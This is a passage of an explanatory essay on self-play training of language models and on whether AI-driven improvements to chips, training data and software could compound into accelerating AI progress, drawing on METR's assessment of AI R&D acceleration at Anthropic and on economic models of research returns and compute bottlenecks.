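This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. A copy of the model trained on human-written descriptions and tests for the same software scored lower throughout.

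When Wei's team asked only for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These bugs were valid, but the model learned the least from them. Results were best when the team told it either to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes recorded in the project's history. The proposer's reward, which again favoured bugs with a low solve rate, worked hardly any better than rewarding every valid bug equally. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model can't learn enough about how to write a better bug from one noisy number. Together with the small effect in Absolute Zero, this suggests that human instructions about what to write have mattered more than the reward formulas.

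The supply of new problems mattered. A model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept writing new bugs.

In theorem proving, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step and reject wrong proofs. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) trains one model as both conjecturer and prover. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains that the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and returns a related theorem. Training favours conjectures that the prover can prove but rarely does. Dong and Ma report that their system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method, which repeatedly trained a model on its own correct proofs.

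Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics, however varied the starting theorems are. The theoretical paper suggests a reason, since it treats conjecturing as a random walk between related theorems and guarantees progress only if these theorems are well connected. If a hundred inequalities lead mostly to one another and only one leads to number theory, the walk will spend a long time on inequalities.

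Several methods from late 2026 try to measure directly whether a problem is useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates how training on a new problem would change the solver's parameters and how training on a set of reference tasks would change them. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A hard puzzle would therefore earn little if training on it didn't help with the reference tasks. When the only reference task is the problem the proposer started from, the reward also falls as the new problem becomes more similar to it, because otherwise the proposer would do best by copying it.

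*SWE-growth* (2026) looks for software bugs that a teacher model repairs more often than the student does, which suggests that the student could still learn from them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) takes a simpler approach, removing duplicates, keeping only problems that the solver sometimes but not always solves, and mixing 80% new problems with 20% older ones.

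### Is it really "zero data"?

AlphaGo Zero had a good claim to the "zero" in its name, since it started with random parameters and the rules of the game. The language models in these experiments had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, code and mathematics. Absolute Zero is "zero" in the much narrower sense that it used no human-written problems or answers during self-play. People still chose the three types of Python problem and wrote the instructions.

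The starting model makes a large difference. Absolute Zero added 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points to Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Training on human-written problems added 4.5 points to the same Llama model. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, cites evidence that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness, so part of their gain may not come from the content of the problems. Wingard's own five-day attempt was inconclusive. The model's accuracy rose by about 10 points, but for most of that time it could not write problems in the right format and practised on ready-made ones.

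Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.1 after R-Zero and 49.0 after reinforcement learning on human-labelled maths problems. Since R-Zero did as well despite its many wrong labels, probably neither method taught the model much new mathematics. Both may mainly have made it more reliable at what it could already do, which is also the main issue in the pass@k dispute. But using both methods gave 51.3, so their effects were not exactly the same.

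Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material cannot add knowledge beyond the rules of the environment and what the model already knows. They compare such a model to a person alone with a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of the language but not what programmers have worked out in real projects. The data processing inequality supports their claim about facts, but AlphaGo Zero learned new skills from the rules alone.

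Many newer systems therefore bring in outside material. Wei's model works on real software projects, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents with a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer up to five examples from existing data each time it writes a question, to keep the questions from drifting. These methods still save a great deal of work because people no longer have to write each problem and its answer.

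## Whether these gains compound into faster AI progress

AI models now improve parts of the chips they run on, and they write a growing share of the text and problems that later models learn from. If better models also do both jobs better, each generation could speed up the next. The argument has four premises:

1. AI improves chips and training data.
2. Better chips and data make better AI.
3. Better AI improves chips and data further.
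4. From one round to the next, the gains do not shrink, and the rounds do not lengthen, enough to stop the acceleration.

Gains can compound without accelerating AI progress. Google's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If each new model made another 1% cut possible, ten rounds would cut training time by 9.6%, but progress from this source would continue at the same pace. It would accelerate only if later cuts were larger or came sooner.

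### What better chips and data have done for models

AI clearly improves training data. Developers train on trillions of tokens of rephrased text, and models write tasks and checkers that people used to write by hand. In chip design, OpenAI's models shrank important circuits in Jalapeño by an estimated 10% to 13%. OpenAI's experts could have made the same changes with another month's work, but a change that the team would otherwise have dropped for lack of time is still an improvement. Agents still fail most benchmark tasks that run from specification to layout, but AI can improve chips without designing whole ones or outdoing experts.

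These gains differ widely in how much they improve AI models. Jalapeño's smaller circuits are worth perhaps 3% to 5% more computing power, or about a month of ordinary progress. Reinforcement learning on checked answers has probably done far more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not release o1, the first well-known reasoning model, until that September. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, which fits o1's release better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning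 models.

Some synthetic data only helps weaker models catch up, because it trains them on a stronger model's outputs. This process, called distillation, cannot explain all of the gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at maths without a teacher model, by training on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. Even if such training mostly makes a model more reliable, as Yue's team argued, a model that writes a correct kernel nine times in ten is far more useful to researchers than one that does so once in ten.

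### Whether better models do these jobs better

Anthropic tests each of its models by having it speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Research judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic showed its models research sessions up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier Opus 4.5.

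The 52-fold result is weak evidence about the speed of large training runs, because engineers have already heavily optimized the code for those runs. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving for Gemini is a more realistic example.

For training data, the best evidence against the premise comes from rephrasing. In the experiments by Kang's and Niklaus's teams, using larger models to rephrase text soon stopped helping. But rephrasing is easy, so a small model may already do it well enough. Building an environment with a reliable checker is much harder, and DeepSeek now uses several agents to build and inspect each one. Better models should help more there, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much.

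In chip design, Verkor's agent went from designing a textbook processor in December 2025 to designing an accelerator with no known precedent, using models from April 2026. The company also rebuilt the agent between the two designs, so the newer models account for only part of the improvement. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a summary of research on such loops, assumes, without testing, that capabilities will keep advancing. That is reasonable for exploring the consequences, but it provides no support for the assumption itself.

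### How fast the returns diminish

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists describe this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times output doubles when total research to date doubles. For AI software, output can mean how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling total research makes the software four times as good by this measure if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

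To double output once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does per month grows in step with output. The monthly effort is then twice as large for each new doubling, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

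| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 64 years | 98 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 9.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 4.0 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.6 months | 2.3 years |

The lowest and highest values come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They put the median r for AI software at 1.2 and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of the probability is therefore above 1, which makes acceleration only slightly more likely than not. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition.

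The estimates are so uncertain partly because nobody has good records of how much research went into a field. In the past, the computing power for experiments also grew with the number of researchers. Counting only the researchers therefore attributes to them gains that came partly from the computers, which makes r too high for a future in which AI labour grows but computing power doesn't.

The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever. If it stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. Software must approach some limit before then, and r would fall as it did. The distance to that limit matters as much as the value of r today.

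### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Synthetic data and faster kernels belong to the software loop, and better circuits belong to the chip technology loop. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. The delays in this table come from the projects and estimates discussed earlier, except for the time to build a factory.

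| Loop | What AI improves | Typical delay before the next round benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, kernels | Days to months, for experiments and training |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | About 13 months from tape-out to first use for Jalapeño |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | About two years for a large data centre, often longer for a chip factory |

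Forethought expects the software loop to speed up first, since new software doesn't have to be manufactured. The loops that involve chips could still accelerate progress later, even if the software loop runs into diminishing returns.

The returns to chip research have been very high. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971, while the research effort needed to achieve this grew by about 7% a year. So r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort, was about 5. But much of the improvement came from better manufacturing, which AI has to test in real factories, and a high r does not shorten the wait for the factory.

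The best-funded startup in this area is Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after their work on AlphaChip. Huxiu reports that it raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. It is one of a group of companies that rebuild the design process around AI and deliver custom designs or finished chips, so that many more firms can have their own hardware. Jeff Dean, who co-wrote Goldie and Mirhoseini's reply to Markov, has founded Discovery Loop, which also plans to work on chip design.

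How engineers spend their time gives the plan some support. An expert interviewed by Huxiu said that writing and verifying RTL code takes 12 to 14 months of a two-year project for a complex chip. AI can work on both tasks with fast software tools. Even if it did them instantly, about a year of design work would remain before tape-out. Huxiu adds that a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after layout. The established chip companies, which hold most of the real designs, may also see Ricursive as a competitor and refuse to share them. Investors' interest shows that they think the chip loop could be profitable, but it could be profitable without accelerating AI progress.

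### Measurements at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

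Other reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, and scores on the benchmarks are close to the maximum.

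METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this includes the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He also concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, though the internal models make that reading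 much harder to defend.

A doubled rate of progress is not yet evidence that the gains compound, because METR compared two periods, and a single step up to a faster but constant rate would produce the same result. The full argument requires the rate to keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

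Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development AI performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the main figure in September, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

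These ratings come from the company's own model, which may overrate or underrate its contribution. Leading a quarter of the work also does not by itself make research much faster. If the tasks Claude leads had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would finish their work 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any much larger effect has to come from the tasks people and Claude do together.

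Neither measurement isolates the effect of chip design or synthetic data. METR gives no figures for separate stages of training, and Anthropic's index covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic was still hiring a chip team this autumn, so chips that its own models helped design can't have contributed much to its acceleration. Synthetic data and training environments may have contributed a lot, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

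Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models from mid-July were already past its early-warning threshold.

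### Computing power as the bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone may not speed up progress for long. Cotra's calculation shows how much extra labour a doubling would take:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If each normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods account for two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
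2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow any faster than before, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people tend to judge their own productivity poorly, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

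Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers have become more productive also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

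If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli estimates that after accounting for compute, AI explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. The effects of AI and compute are hard to separate, because the additional compute would have been less useful without AI to design and run the experiments. But if Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will require a lot more hardware.

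The formula also raises the value of r that acceleration requires. If research compute stays fixed while AI labour grows in step with output, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 22% longer than the one before. (This applies to estimates of r that assume labour and compute grow together. One that already allows for fixed compute needs no further correction.)

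The bottleneck could be much tighter than this. Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, and only labour grows. If progress is proportional to the square root of their product, ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times as fast, and adding labour can speed it up without limit. If progress is instead 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can double it.

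Economists have tried to find out which case is closer to reality. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two analyses. Labour could easily replace compute in one, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that the need for experiments would limit the effect of automating AI research. Davidson has replied that AI researchers could choose their experiments better and run smaller ones, and that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. That reply is convincing for ideas that work the same way at any size, but some improvements in small models disappear in large ones, and only a large experiment can reveal this.

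METR's result gives some reason to doubt the tightest version, a limit of 2. If methods at Anthropic are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, mainly because of labour, progress has already passed that limit. But if research compute also grew, the limit would have risen with it, so Tadepalli's objection applies here too.

Synthetic data adds to the demand for compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to write a token and 6N to train on it. If half of its answers are correct and training uses only those, each token used for training requires 2N/0.5 + 6N = 10N operations. If only 1% are correct, each requires 2N/0.01 + 6N = 206N, about 20 times as much. A better model solves more of the problems but has less to learn from them, so the developer has to move on to harder ones. Checking the answers also takes compute, especially when it involves testing whole chips. All of this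 uses machines that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

The more research AI can do, the more the supply of computing power matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which only compute limits the pace. Chip design would then be more valuable than it is now, since better chips help with experiments as well as training. Smaller circuits would still have only a modest immediate effect. In Greenblatt's formula, 3% more research compute speeds up software progress by about 1.3%, and the chips providing it would arrive more than a year after tape-out.
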